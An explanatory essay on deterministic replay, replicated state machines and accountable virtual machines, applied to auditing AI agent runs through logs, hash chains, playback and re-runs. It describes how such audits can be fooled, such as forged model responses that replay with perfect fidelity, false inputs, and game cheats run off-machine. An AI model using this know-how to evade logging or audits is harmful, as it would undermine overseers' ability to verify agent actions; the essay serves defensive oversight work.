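# Deterministic replay and synchronised replicas for auditing AI agents

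## Ordered logs, replicas and the parts of an AI agent

Deterministic replay reproduces what a program did, using a record of its starting state and every input it received, in order. Anyone who has that record can rerun the program and watch it do the same things. State machine replication applies this idea to several copies at once. Identical copies of a deterministic program stay identical if they receive the same inputs in the same order.

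Deterministic replay and synchronised replicas come from ordinary software, but they could also help people oversee AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model reads messages, chooses actions such as running a command or sending an email, and continues from the results. If an agent were deterministic, an auditor could reconstruct what it did from a log, or check it step by step against a second copy. But agents usually choose their words partly at random, the arithmetic behind those words can vary from run to run, and they act on an outside world that nobody can return to an earlier state. The guarantees these techniques give in ordinary software hold better for some parts of an agent than for others.

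### The state machine approach

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a state machine by a set of possible commands, a set of possible states, and a function that takes a command and a state and returns the next state. With s for the current state, x for the input and s' for the next state, one step is

s' = f(s, x)

*Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (Dolev, Hendin and colleagues, 2025) calls the machine deterministic if f always returns the same result for the same input and state. The guarantee follows by induction. If two copies start in the same state and process the same first input, they reach the same second state, and the same reasoning applies to each later input. The copies never need to compare their states, as long as they agree on the inputs and their order.

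*Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* is famous for things other than state machines. In his commentary on the paper, Lamport complains that people have insisted to him that it contains nothing about them, and says he reread it to make sure it did.

Schneider (1990) developed the idea into a general method in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*. He defines a state machine by the condition that the sequence of requests completely determines its outputs, "independent of time and any other activity in a system". Keeping replicas synchronised then has two requirements. Agreement means that every working replica receives every request, and order means that every working replica processes those requests in the same relative order.

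A bank account, an example also used in a Princeton lecture on replicated state machines, shows why Agreement alone is not enough. Two copies of an account each start at 100 and receive two requests, a deposit of 50 and a fee of 10 per cent of the balance.

| | Start | After first request | After second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A: deposit, then fee | 100 | 150 | 135 |
| Copy B: fee, then deposit | 100 | 90 | 140 |

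Both copies received both requests and computed correctly, yet their balances differ by 5, the fee on the deposit. The gap grows if a customer now asks to withdraw 138 and the program forbids overdrafts. Copy A rejects the request and stays at 135, while copy B pays out and drops to 2. The yes-or-no overdraft rule has turned a difference of 5 into one of 133, and language models apply a rule of this kind at every step.

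Requests can be reordered safely if they commute, which Schneider defines as giving the same final state and the same sequence of outputs in either order. Two deposits leave the same balance in either order, but if each also prints the new balance, the printouts differ and the deposits no longer commute.

Replicas need a protocol to agree on the order of commands. In Lamport's version, each process keeps a counter, raises it between events, and stamps its messages with the current value. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the stamp. Ordering commands by stamp, with a fixed ranking of the processes to break ties, gives one sequence that respects cause and effect. A process may execute a command stamped T once it has learned of every command stamped T or earlier. Lamport noted that a single failed process halts the whole system. According to Hauck and Heß's *Linearizability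 and State-Machine Replication* (2024), present-day systems typically rely on a consensus protocol that delivers all requests to all replicas in one order even when some replicas crash or misbehave.

Either way, the result is an ordered log, an append-only record in which every entry has one agreed position in a single sequence. In *I Heart Logs*, Jay Kreps derives a style of distributed system from the ordered log and the replication principle.

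Schneider wanted replicas to survive faults. If a faulty replica simply stops, t + 1 replicas tolerate t failures, because any answer that still arrives is correct. If a faulty replica may return anything, including malicious answers (a Byzantine failure), the service needs 2t + 1 replicas and takes the majority's output. Agreeing on the log despite such replicas usually requires still more replicas. Hauck and Heß give the typical limit as fewer than a third of the replicas faulty. An overseer can also use replicas for auditing, because when the program is deterministic and the log is undisputed, a copy whose output differs from the others has malfunctioned or been tampered with.

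Determinism also restricts how one can write the program. Schneider's example is a controller that adjusts an actuator according to a sensor's readings. If the controller is a single loop that reads the sensor, computes and writes to the actuator, it is not a state machine, because its outputs depend on how fast the loop runs. Schneider fixes this by moving the reading into a separate client process, which sends each value to the controller as a request. The sensor is still unpredictable, but its readings now have a place in the sequence of requests, and every copy of the controller receives the same ones. Many of the techniques engineers use to make agents replayable are versions of this change.

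### What an agent consists of

*Harness Engineering* (2026) adopts the formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that surrounds the language model, builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and stores its history. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds less visible duties, such as validating results, retrying after failures and deciding when to stop. The environment lies outside both the model and the harness, and includes files, databases, web pages, clocks and people.

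*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a state machine that runs in a loop. In each round, the harness assembles a context from the current state, the model generates an output, the harness parses that output into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the harness updates the state. The paper's running example is a customer-support agent that can look up an order, issue a refund or escalate the case to a human.

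Their definition of the state includes the environment (the order database, the clock and the support queue). Replication works better with a narrower state that holds the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the harness code and its settings, the message history, any stored memory, and the position of the random number generator. Every user message, tool result and clock reading is then logged as an input, as in Schneider's sensor repair. This removes the need to copy the order database, because the log contains the results it returned to the agent.

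### One step of a language model

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. It produces one token at a time, and each step has two parts:

logits = F(weights, token history)

token = choose(logits, random numbers)

F is the neural network. It takes all the tokens so far, including those the model has generated, and returns the logits, one score for every token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which include a vector for each position in the text. Each token's logit is the dot product of the final vector at the last position and a learned vector for that token. In Hydari and Iqbal's miniature example, the final vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the learned vector for the token "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), so the token scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0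 × 0.5 = 2.5.

The second part, the sampler, contains the deliberate randomness. It converts the scores into probabilities by taking exp(score / T) for each token and dividing by the sum over all tokens. T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out, as Hydari and Iqbal's figures for a four-token vocabulary show:

| | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny |
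|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.5 | 1.35 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Probability at T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Probability at T = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

To sample, the program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose interval contains it. Suppose the draw is 0.60. At T = 1, it falls in the first interval, which ends at 0.637, and the agent looks up the order. At T = 2, the first interval ends at 0.453 and the second at 0.708, so the same draw makes the agent escalate. The record should therefore include the temperature as well as the random numbers. At T = 0, most implementations skip the draw and pick the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

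A model that samples its tokens can still be replicated, because the random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm. A pseudo-random number generator that starts from the same seed produces the same stream, so the seed and the position in the stream (together the sampler state) fix every future draw. Hydari and Iqbal repeat the classical induction for two copies of a model. If the arithmetic is identical, equal weights and equal histories give equal logits. Equal sampler states then give equal draws, so both copies choose the same token and their histories stay equal. Their script loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor, gives each its own generator with the same seed, and checks that the sampled texts match.

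The chosen token joins the history and the next step begins. Token 51 has to wait for token 50, because token 50 is part of its input. Engineers call this one-at-a-time generation "decode". When the tokens are already known, as with a user's prompt, the model can process many positions in a single pass, which is called "prefill". *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this works because the request specifies the prompt tokens, so the system does not need to sample them.

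In both phases the model computes vectors called keys and values for every token, which it uses when it processes later tokens. Serving software stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. *PrefillShare* (2026) describes a model step as a function that takes the new input and the existing cache, and returns the next token and an addition to the cache. The cache saves an agent a lot of computation, because when a tool result comes back after many rounds, the model only has to process the new tokens. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this operation append prefill.

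A log can leave out the KV cache, and a replica can rebuild it instead of copying it, because the weights and the token history determine it up to small differences in arithmetic. When someone checks an old run, the agent's output tokens are already known, so the checker can process the whole transcript as prefill instead of generating it again token by token.

### What can separate two copies

Suppose two copies of an agent start out the same, with equal weights, harness and history. (A provider who updates the model without notice has already broken that assumption.) Four things can still drive them apart:

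- Different or reordered inputs. Two tool calls that run in parallel may return in one order for one copy and in the other order for its twin, as with the deposit and the fee. A timeout or a scheduling decision counts as an input too if it affects what the harness does next.
- Different random numbers. The seeds may differ, or one copy may have consumed an extra draw from the same stream.
- Different arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters slightly, and that order can change with the other requests a server is handling.
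- A changed environment. The web page has a new headline, or the first copy has already issued the refund that the second copy is about to consider.

Setting the temperature to zero removes only the variation that comes from random sampling. *WatchPoint* (2026) unintentionally tested how much variation remains. It ran a coding agent at temperature zero, with and without a simulated user who intervened only after a failed first attempt, so first attempts should have had the same results in both conditions. Across 50 software projects, however, the first attempt passed in one condition and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks. With a second model, this happened on 104 of 820. Both rates are above one in ten, but the comparison does not show whether arithmetic or the environment caused the differences.

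*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs token by token. For one coding agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the default temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair of temperature-zero runs with a different model, the first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical, but the runs diverged at token 94 and reached opposite outcomes. An agent has probably received little or nothing from its tools that early in a run, so arithmetic is the more likely cause of the divergence.

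The mechanism is the same as for the overdraft rule in the bank account example. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the logits can swap their ranking. A different token then enters the history, so every later step works from a different input, and the harness may soon parse a different action.

### Three ways to replay an agent

"Replaying" an agent can mean three procedures. Suppose a log shows that a customer asked for a refund, the model returned a call to look up the order, the tool returned the order, and the model then escalated the case.

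Recorded playback serves the logged model responses back to the harness instead of running the model again. It tests whether the harness, given those responses, produces the actions in the record. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a runtime that works this way, finding each stored response by a hash of the request. The model's output can be random, but *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires the harness to be deterministic and the log to hold every model response, tool observation, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state. Playback does not protect against forged log entries, because it serves a made-up model response in the same way as a real one.

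Forced recomputation runs the model again over the recorded tokens and compares its scores or activations with the record. This tests whether this model would have computed those tokens and numbers from the recorded history. In the example, a checker would feed in the conversation up to the escalation and see what score the model gives to escalating. The model is given the recorded history at every position, even where it would now generate a different token, so a small arithmetic difference at token 94 stays small and cannot change the tokens used in the rest of the comparison.

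A free re-run starts the agent again from the same point and lets it generate new tokens, to test what it does when it meets the same situation again. The experimenter has to decide how to handle the environment. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools afresh, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or a rule for answering tool calls. A fixed list of old tool results is not enough, because the agent may make a call that it never made in the original run. If a free re-run of the refund case ends in a refund, the agent may simply escalate in some runs and not in others, so the result is not evidence that anyone falsified the log. Estimating how often the agent escalates takes many runs.

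### Monitors and replicas

A live overseer can subscribe to the agent's log and receive each entry as it arrives. An overseer that receives the agent's inputs is a replica if it also holds the agent's state, and otherwise a monitor.

In the bank account example, a fraud detector that receives a deposit of 50 and a fee of 10 per cent, but not the opening balance, cannot check whether 135 is the right result. It can still flag an unusual deposit, such as one of ten million. Similarly, a monitoring model that reads an agent's messages can assess whether a proposed refund looks reasonable, but it cannot predict the agent's next token or reproduce its activations, because it has different weights, a different prompt or a different sampler state.

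A replica that joins a running system, such as a repaired machine, must first reach the state a working replica would have at that point in the log. In Schneider's procedure, an existing replica sends the new one its state and pending requests, then relays new requests until the new replica receives them directly. If a program's state depends only on the last k inputs, the new replica can instead listen for k inputs and is then up to date. An agent that kept only its most recent messages would nearly meet this condition. But most harnesses carry older material forward in summaries and memory files, so a new replica needs either the full history or a trusted copy of the state. If the agent samples, the new replica also needs the sampler state.

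Because a replica holds the agent's state, it can detect any departure from what the agent's program would have done. But it also repeats every mistake the program makes. If the model issues a refund it should refuse, a perfect replica will issue it too and report no discrepancy. A monitor built on a different model is more independent and might flag the refund.

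## Accountable virtual machines and audit by replay

A replica repeats everything the original program does, so an overseer can use one to check whether somebody else's machine ran that program. A company that rents a server can see which messages go in and out, but it cannot see whether the server ran the company's software or an altered version. Replay lets the company check this afterwards.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes such an audit for networks whose computers belong to different organisations. Each computer logs its messages and its program's inputs and outputs. A few other computers, called its witnesses, fetch the log at intervals, run the logged inputs through their own copy of the program, and compare the outputs with those in the log. Because the witnesses use the program itself as the standard, nobody has to write a separate description of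 correct behaviour. The program must be deterministic, so the saved state includes any random seed.

Developers had to build PeerReview into the source code of each application. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) removed that requirement by auditing a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware, controls everything that enters or leaves the virtual machine, so it can keep the log without changing the programs inside.

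### Recording a machine's inputs

In the paper's basic scenario, Alice relies on software running on Bob's machine, which she can reach only over the network. Bob's hypervisor applies Schneider's sensor repair to the entire PC by logging every input that could not be recomputed during replay, such as network packets, keystrokes, clock readings and hardware interrupts.

When an input arrives at a moment the program did not choose, the log must also record the exact point in the execution. The hypervisor identifies this point by the instruction the processor had reached and the number of branches it had counted. Clock time is too imprecise, because the same instructions can take longer on one run than on another. The log can omit disk reads, because Alice has the original disk image and her replay will return the same data. Thread scheduling also repeats on replay if the log includes the timer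 interrupts.

The prototype could give each virtual machine only one processor core, because the VMware product it was built on could not replay more than one. Replay on several cores was already possible in 2010, but with substantially higher overhead.

### A log that shows tampering

Bob keeps the log, and Bob may be the one who is cheating. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore link the entries with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. The hash of entry i is

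h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ s_i ‖ t_i ‖ H(c_i)), with h_0 = 0

where s_i is the entry's sequence number, t_i its type (a sent message, for instance), c_i its content, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Because each hash includes the one before it, the latest hash depends on the whole log so far. With every message it sends, Bob's machine includes an authenticator, which is the sequence number and hash of the matching log entry, signed with the machine's private key. Alice keeps these.

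A toy version with the bank account shows how this exposes an edit. Instead of using a real hash function, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Original content | Hash | Edited content | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deposit of 50 | 50 | Deposit of 50 | 50 |
| 2 | Fee of 10 per cent | 60 | Fee of 20 per cent | 70 |
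| 3 | Withdrawal of 38 | 58 | Withdrawal of 38 | 28 |

Suppose Alice received an authenticator for entry 3, so she holds the value 58 signed by Bob. Bob later changes the fee to 20 per cent. If he leaves the old hashes in place, the check fails at entry 2, because 7 × 50 + 20 = 370 ends in 70 and the log has 60. If he recomputes the hashes, the chain ends in 28, not the 58 he signed. Under the toy rule, he could still get 58 by also changing the withdrawal to 68, since 7 × 70 + 68 = 558. With a real hash function, finding such a compensating change is computationally infeasible.

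Bob could also keep two logs and show each customer a different one. In PeerReview's example, a server with 10 units of storage grants 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each grant is correct on its own, so a log that contains only one replays without error. To catch this, the clients forward their authenticators to the server's witnesses, who demand a single log that contains every signed hash, which a server with two logs cannot produce.

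A hash chain protects entries only after Bob has committed to them, so it doesn't stop him from writing a false entry in the first place. Alice signs every message she sends, so Bob cannot log one she never wrote. His machine must also return a signed acknowledgement, so he cannot later deny having received her message. But no one else signs keystrokes or clock readings, so Bob could still record false ones.

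### Running the audit

Alice downloads a stretch of the log and checks its hashes, signatures and acknowledgements. She then starts her own virtual machine from the agreed image, feeds in the logged inputs at the recorded points, and compares each output with the log. The audit stops at the first discrepancy, such as a packet that appears in the replay but not in the log.

Alice does not need to trust Bob's hypervisor, even though it writes the log. The authenticators fix which messages his machine exchanged with her. If no run of the reference software could have produced those messages, Bob cannot invent inputs that make the replay succeed.

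When an audit fails, Alice can give the log and the authenticators to a third party, who repeats the checks on another copy of the reference image. The third party does not have to trust Alice or Bob, because the signatures tie the log to Bob's machine and a deterministic replay gives everyone the same result. This also protects Bob, because no valid evidence can exist against a machine that ran correctly unless someone can forge his signature.

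Bob may refuse to hand over the log. His authenticators prove that the missing entries exist, and other users can stop dealing with him until he produces them. However, PeerReview classes an unresponsive machine only as suspected, because a network failure looks the same from outside.

An auditor who accepts logged values without checking them can confirm a false result. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes how this could happen with web servers that read from a shared database. Suppose an account holds 100, but a dishonest server logs that it read 500 and sends the customer a page showing 500. A replay that uses the logged value will produce the same false page and approve it. Recorded playback of an agent has the same weakness. The paper's system, Orochi, takes the value for each read from the latest write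 in the log and checks that the replayed requests produce those writes.

### Catching cheats in Counterstrike

Haeberlen and colleagues tested their system on Counterstrike, a multiplayer shooting game. They note in their conference talk that the game stores each player's ammunition count locally, so opponents cannot directly see whether someone has tampered with it. In the experiment, three players started from the same image of Windows and the game, and each could audit the others' logs.

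The researchers downloaded 26 cheats from discussion forums and found that each had to be installed inside the virtual machine. The cheater's machine would then differ from the reference image, and the replay would almost certainly diverge. For 22 of the cheats, detection depends on how they were built. An aimbot, which aims the player's weapon automatically, could for example run on a separate computer instead and send fake mouse movements through the USB port. At least 4 of the 26 would fail an audit no matter how they were built, because they cause network behaviour that no correct run could produce. For example, no sequence of mouse clicks could make an unmodified game fire 31 shots when the player has only 30 rounds.

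The claim that the system detects all 26 cheats is based on this analysis. The researchers ran only four of the cheats, choosing ones that did not need a graphics library their setup lacked. In each test, the cheater failed the audit and the honest players passed.

The performance costs were moderate for a game:

| | Ordinary machine | Accountable virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 158 | 137 |
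| Network round trip | 0.19 ms | about 5 ms |
| Data sent by the hosting machine | 22 kbit/s | 215.5 kbit/s |

Most of the 13 per cent drop in frame rate came from recording inputs, since switching on VMware's own recording alone lowered it by about 11 per cent. The log grew by about 480 MB an hour, or 148 MB after compression. More than 70 per cent of the log was information for the replay, and the rest was hashes and signatures.

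With its standard frame-rate limit on, Counterstrike waits between frames by reading the clock repeatedly, and each reading is an input that has to be logged. This made the log grow 18 times faster, until the researchers had the hypervisor slightly delay repeated clock readings.

Auditing took nearly as long as playing. The audit of a log covering 2,216 seconds took 2,031 seconds, including 1,977 for the replay and about 7 for checking signatures and format. Players could also audit each other during the game. During these audits, the replay fell about four seconds behind for every minute of play, but slowing the game by 5 per cent let it keep up.

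### Cheaper audits

Replaying an entire run is practical for a game but often not for a busy server. An auditor can instead check only parts of the log. The hypervisor saves the machine's state at intervals, and the auditor replays a few segments between these snapshots. Haeberlen and colleagues tried this on a database server that ran for 75 minutes with a snapshot every five minutes. They found that each check took a fixed amount of work to fetch the snapshot, plus an amount roughly proportional to the length of log replayed.

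Snapshots taken every five minutes divide 75 minutes into 15 segments. An auditor who replays three at random has a 20 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs in only one. Replaying the other segments may not reveal the fault. If Bob changes a balance from 100 to 1,000 in a segment nobody checks, every later segment starts from 1,000 and replays without error. Spot checks therefore suit faults that recur, or systems that often reset their state.

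Orochi instead saves work by batching requests. Many requests to a web application follow the same path through the code, so the auditor runs them together and performs each instruction they share only once. Tan and colleagues report audits 5.6 to 10.9 times faster than plain re-execution, with less than 10 per cent extra processor load on the server, although the auditor has to store a copy of the server's database. *Efficient Auditing of Event-driven Web Applications* (Tzialla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to the event-driven style of most modern web frameworks, but adds more load to the server. On a wiki application, the server did 1.2 to 2.8 times the processing of an unmodified one. Both systems need a trusted device in front of the server to record the true requests and responses.

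### What a match leaves open

Haeberlen and colleagues call Bob's machine correct if the reference machine can produce the same network output when it starts in the same state and receives the same network inputs. By that definition, a full audit reports every faulty machine and never reports a correct one. Anyone can check the evidence of a mismatch. If the outputs match, the audit shows only that the reference software would have behaved this way on the logged inputs, so Bob could also pass by running different software that was indistinguishable from outside.

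A match also does not show that the inputs were true. PeerReview gives the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The replay uses the same false reading and reproduces the false report. An aimbot on a separate computer evades the audit in the same way, because the log contains mouse movements that no human made and the replay repeats them. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest keyboards and mice that sign their own events, but a robot arm pressing the keys would still evade this check.

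Replay also misses bugs in the reference software, because it repeats them. The researchers disabled software installation in the Counterstrike image because a player could otherwise have installed a cheat during the game, and the replay would have installed it too and shown no discrepancy. An audit also cannot expose behaviour that the program permits but its designers did not want, such as contributing no space to a shared storage system that allows this.

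Replay can still help investigators look for bugs, although comparing outputs alone will not find them. During the replay, an auditor can run analysis tools that would be too slow for a live system, for example to trace whether untrusted data ended up somewhere dangerous. Tan and colleagues describe replaying old requests against a corrected version of the program to see whether any responses change.

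Some misconduct does not change the content or order of the machine's outputs. For instance, Bob may read Alice's private data from his machine's memory. A compromised machine can also leak secrets by varying the delays between otherwise correct messages. Ordinary replay does not reproduce these delays, but Chen, Moore and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels with Time-Deterministic Replay*, built a virtual machine for Java programs that repeats the original timing to within 1.85 per cent, close enough to detect the altered delays.

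An audit usually finds a fault after it has had its effect. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that accountability alone is not enough when the damage is serious and permanent. Their examples are deleting every copy of a file and dispensing cash from a machine.

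## Replaying an agent from recorded model responses

Recorded playback applies the method of accountable virtual machines to an agent's harness. It treats the language model as an outside source of input, like the network or the keyboard. The harness receives the model's recorded responses instead of running the model again, so random sampling and varying arithmetic don't affect the replay.

Two systems from 2026 replay agents from recorded model responses. ActiveGraph, the runtime described in *The Log is the Agent*, requires developers to build the agent around its log, while agrepl records the network traffic of an existing agent.

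### ActiveGraph

ActiveGraph keeps an append-only list of events. Each event has an identifier, a type, some content, a timestamp and the name of the component that produced it, and it can also point to the event that triggered it. The agent's working state is a graph of objects and the relations between them, such as a company, a question about the company and a claim that answers the question. No component edits this graph directly. The runtime computes it by starting from an empty graph and applying the events in order:

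graph_i = apply(graph_{i−1}, event_i)

This is the state machine step again, with events as the inputs. A simplified log of the refund case would look like this:

| Event | Entry in the log | Graph after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks for a refund on order 17 | Request (open) |
| 2 | The model responds with a call to look up the order | No change |
| 3 | The tool returns the order, priced at 80 | Request (open), order 17 (price 80) |
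| 4 | The model responds with a decision to escalate | No change |
| 5 | The harness marks the request as escalated | Request (escalated), order 17 (price 80) |

An investigator who wants the agent's state at the moment the model chose to escalate can apply the first three events and stop.

The code that acts on the graph is made up of "behaviors", each of which waits for a particular kind of change. When a refund request appears, one behavior might call the model to choose an action and add the output to the log, which may trigger another behavior. To keep behaviors deterministic, ActiveGraph requires them to go through the runtime to read the clock, draw random numbers or contact the outside world. This rule requires programmers to apply Schneider's sensor repair, but the runtime does not enforce it in advance. A behavior that breaks the rule runs normally the first time and causes an error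 only on replay.

ActiveGraph stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, including the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. For a tool call, it hashes the tool's name and arguments. When a behavior makes a request with the same hash during replay, the runtime returns the stored response.

If a developer has changed one word of the prompt, the hash changes and the lookup finds nothing. In permissive mode, the runtime then makes a fresh model call and logs the result as new events. This lets a developer test an edited prompt without paying for the rest of the run again. In strict mode, the runtime reruns every behavior, compares the new events with the recorded ones, and stops at the first difference. A behavior that reads the clock can pass a permissive replay but fails a strict one. An auditor needs strict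 mode because a permissive replay can finish without an error even if some of its model responses are new.

The main example in *The Log is the Agent* is an investment research agent that writes a memo on each of three companies. One run produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader can trace a claim in a memo, such as that one company's quarterly revenue grew by 28 per cent to $42 million, back to the model request that produced it and the document it is based on. The trace does not show that the claim is right, because a model that misread the document would leave an equally complete trace.

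Two runs of this example produce logs that match byte for byte. The example runs offline in under thirty seconds, and all 151 model and tool responses come from files supplied with the software, so the matching logs are evidence only about the harness.

### Forking a run

ActiveGraph can also fork a run by copying its events up to a chosen point and continuing live from there. The runtime rebuilds the earlier state from stored responses, so if a developer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onwards need new model calls. An overseer could fork a run to test whether an agent would still have issued a refund under a stricter instruction.

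*The Log is the Agent* attributes the differences between the two runs to the change. A single pair of runs cannot establish that, because two forks with identical settings could also differ. The overseer would need to compare several forks with the stricter instruction and several without it.

Replaying the agent also doesn't reset the systems outside it. If the original run paid the refund at step 140, the payment system has already sent the money when the fork starts at step 150. *Repair or Resample?* describes a similar method that replays the start of a run and then resumes live. The method guarantees only the part before the resumption point, and only if the experimenter resets, isolates or restores any outside state that matters.

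One way to restore that state is to run the recorded commands again in a fresh environment. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tried this with 111 recorded runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects. The researchers masked some expected differences, using rules fixed in advance, and reproduced 80 of the runs exactly. In the others, the median first mismatch was at step 26, and it almost always came from a command that printed something different each time, such as a random token.

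Two environments can look the same and still behave differently. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined one case from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. The experimenters rebuilt the same state in two ways and sent both copies an identical request. The copies returned the same status but wrote different rows to their databases, because their random number generators were in different states. Aligning the generators removed the difference. An environment's behaviour can therefore depend on the state of its own random number generator, which a log of requests and responses omits.

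### agrepl

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, which works at the network layer. It relays traffic between the agent and the internet through a program called a proxy. The proxy stores each request the agent makes to the model provider or another service, along with the response. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to act as the remote server when communicating with the agent, and as the agent when communicating with the server. Developers do not need to change the agent's code, and the agent can be written in any programming language.

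To replay a run, agrepl starts the agent program again without network access. The proxy computes a key from each request and returns the response stored under that key. The agrepl documentation says "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution", which describes the outside calls, since the agent program itself does run again. When agrepl compares two runs, it separates meaningful differences in the web traffic from noise, such as headers that intermediate servers add.

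Mudasiru replayed runs from five workloads 250 times in total and reports a fidelity of 1.0, with no failed replays. The median time per step fell by 98.3 per cent. At that rate, a step that took two seconds with live services would take 34 milliseconds in replay.

A proxy on its own records fewer inputs than the hypervisor of an accountable virtual machine, which also logs clock readings. If a harness puts the current time into each prompt, its requests will differ on replay, and an exact lookup will fail unless something else fixes the clock. ActiveGraph avoids this by requiring developers to read the time from the log, which is more work for them.

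### What perfect fidelity means

Write the log of a run as a series of requests q_1, q_2, … and responses r_1, r_2, …. During playback, the harness computes each new request from its starting state and the responses so far:

q_{i+1} = harness(start, r_1, …, r_i)

Fidelity is perfect if every computed request and every action the harness takes match the recorded ones. This measure takes the recorded responses as given. The model never runs during replay, which makes replay fast but also means that r_i is never compared with what the named model would have answered to q_i.

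A log can replay perfectly even if it contains a forged model response. Suppose an employee orders an improper refund and the company wants to blame the model. The company writes a fake model response containing a refund request, feeds it to the real harness, and lets the harness continue. Every later request follows correctly from the fake response, so the log replays with a fidelity of 1.0.

Playback would still catch a careless forgery. If the company changed only the model's response in a finished log, from "escalate" to "refund", the harness would issue a refund on replay where the log has an escalation. Playback therefore tests whether the responses and actions in a log are consistent, and anyone who can run the harness can make them consistent. To guard against this, the provider could sign its responses, or a verifier could run the model, as seed-based output checks do.

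*NovaFabric* (2026) describes another recorder for agents and states these limits. It does not claim to reproduce calls to a remote model exactly, because providers change their models over time. Only two of the recorder's five replay modes run the agent's command again. The "exact" mode runs nothing and only reports whether the record includes a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call. An auditor who hears that a run "passed replay" should therefore ask which parts ran.

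Playback is still useful to an auditor who has reason to trust the responses. It can show that the harness issued a refund only when the model's response included a request for one. It also lets a developer test a corrected harness on the responses that caused an earlier failure.

### Repeatable decisions and evidence

Free re-runs, unlike playback, can test whether the model would act the same way again. Raffi Khatchadourian of IBM studied this for financial agents, since regulators want to know why an institution made a decision. The version of *Replayable Financial Agents* presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 covered 74 combinations of model and task, with 12 models from four providers. Each combination ran 8 to 24 times at temperature zero. The paper reported a correlation of 0.45 between how consistently an agent behaved and how faithful its outputs were to the evidence.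 Even at face value, this is a moderate link that accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

The revised text of *Replayable Financial Agents* drops the correlation and leaves open whether repeatable runs are also faithful to the evidence. It keeps 2,957 runs across 12 combinations of model and task, but states that the records cannot show whether the evidence supported the outputs. When an agent's decisions varied between runs, the test software rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool results empty. The field labelled as a faithfulness score recorded only whether the decision matched the answer the author had assigned to the case.

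When the software could not find a valid decision in the model's output, it filled in a default, so an agent that failed in the same way every time could appear perfectly consistent.

The records show that an agent can repeat a decision while behaving differently. On tasks about faulty financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84 per cent of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26 per cent. In one case, which involved a negative trade price, the model decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool that escalates to a human only in the first.

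Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and fuller records. Each model ran three times on 100 invented cases, and a few cases dropped out because of invalid records. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case:

| | Decision | Tool names in order | Tool names, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
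| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

With three runs per case, the lowest possible score is 33.3 per cent, because every run matches itself. The scores in the last column are not far above that. Some of the variation is harmless, such as a differently worded reason for escalating, but some changes the information the agent retrieved. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated in all three runs. In two runs, its search of the history found a record of 50 similar cases, but in the other it used a different search phrase and found nothing.

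Khatchadourian also tested incomplete records. He took the records of 48 runs on simple accounting cases, in which the agents had behaved identically every time, and deleted either the first tool call or all the tool calls from each. The records still agreed perfectly because they were all missing the same calls. A check for required tool names caught the deletion in only 24 of the 48, since the other tasks did not require any tools. Comparing the records with separate ones kept by the software that runs the tools caught all 48.

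### What agent logs leave out

A log can also omit events that changed what an agent did, even if all its entries are true. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) examines the points where a harness moves information between the prompt, the stored history, long-term memory and the outside world. Conventional traces record prompts and tool calls, but often leave out what the harness dropped or altered at these points.

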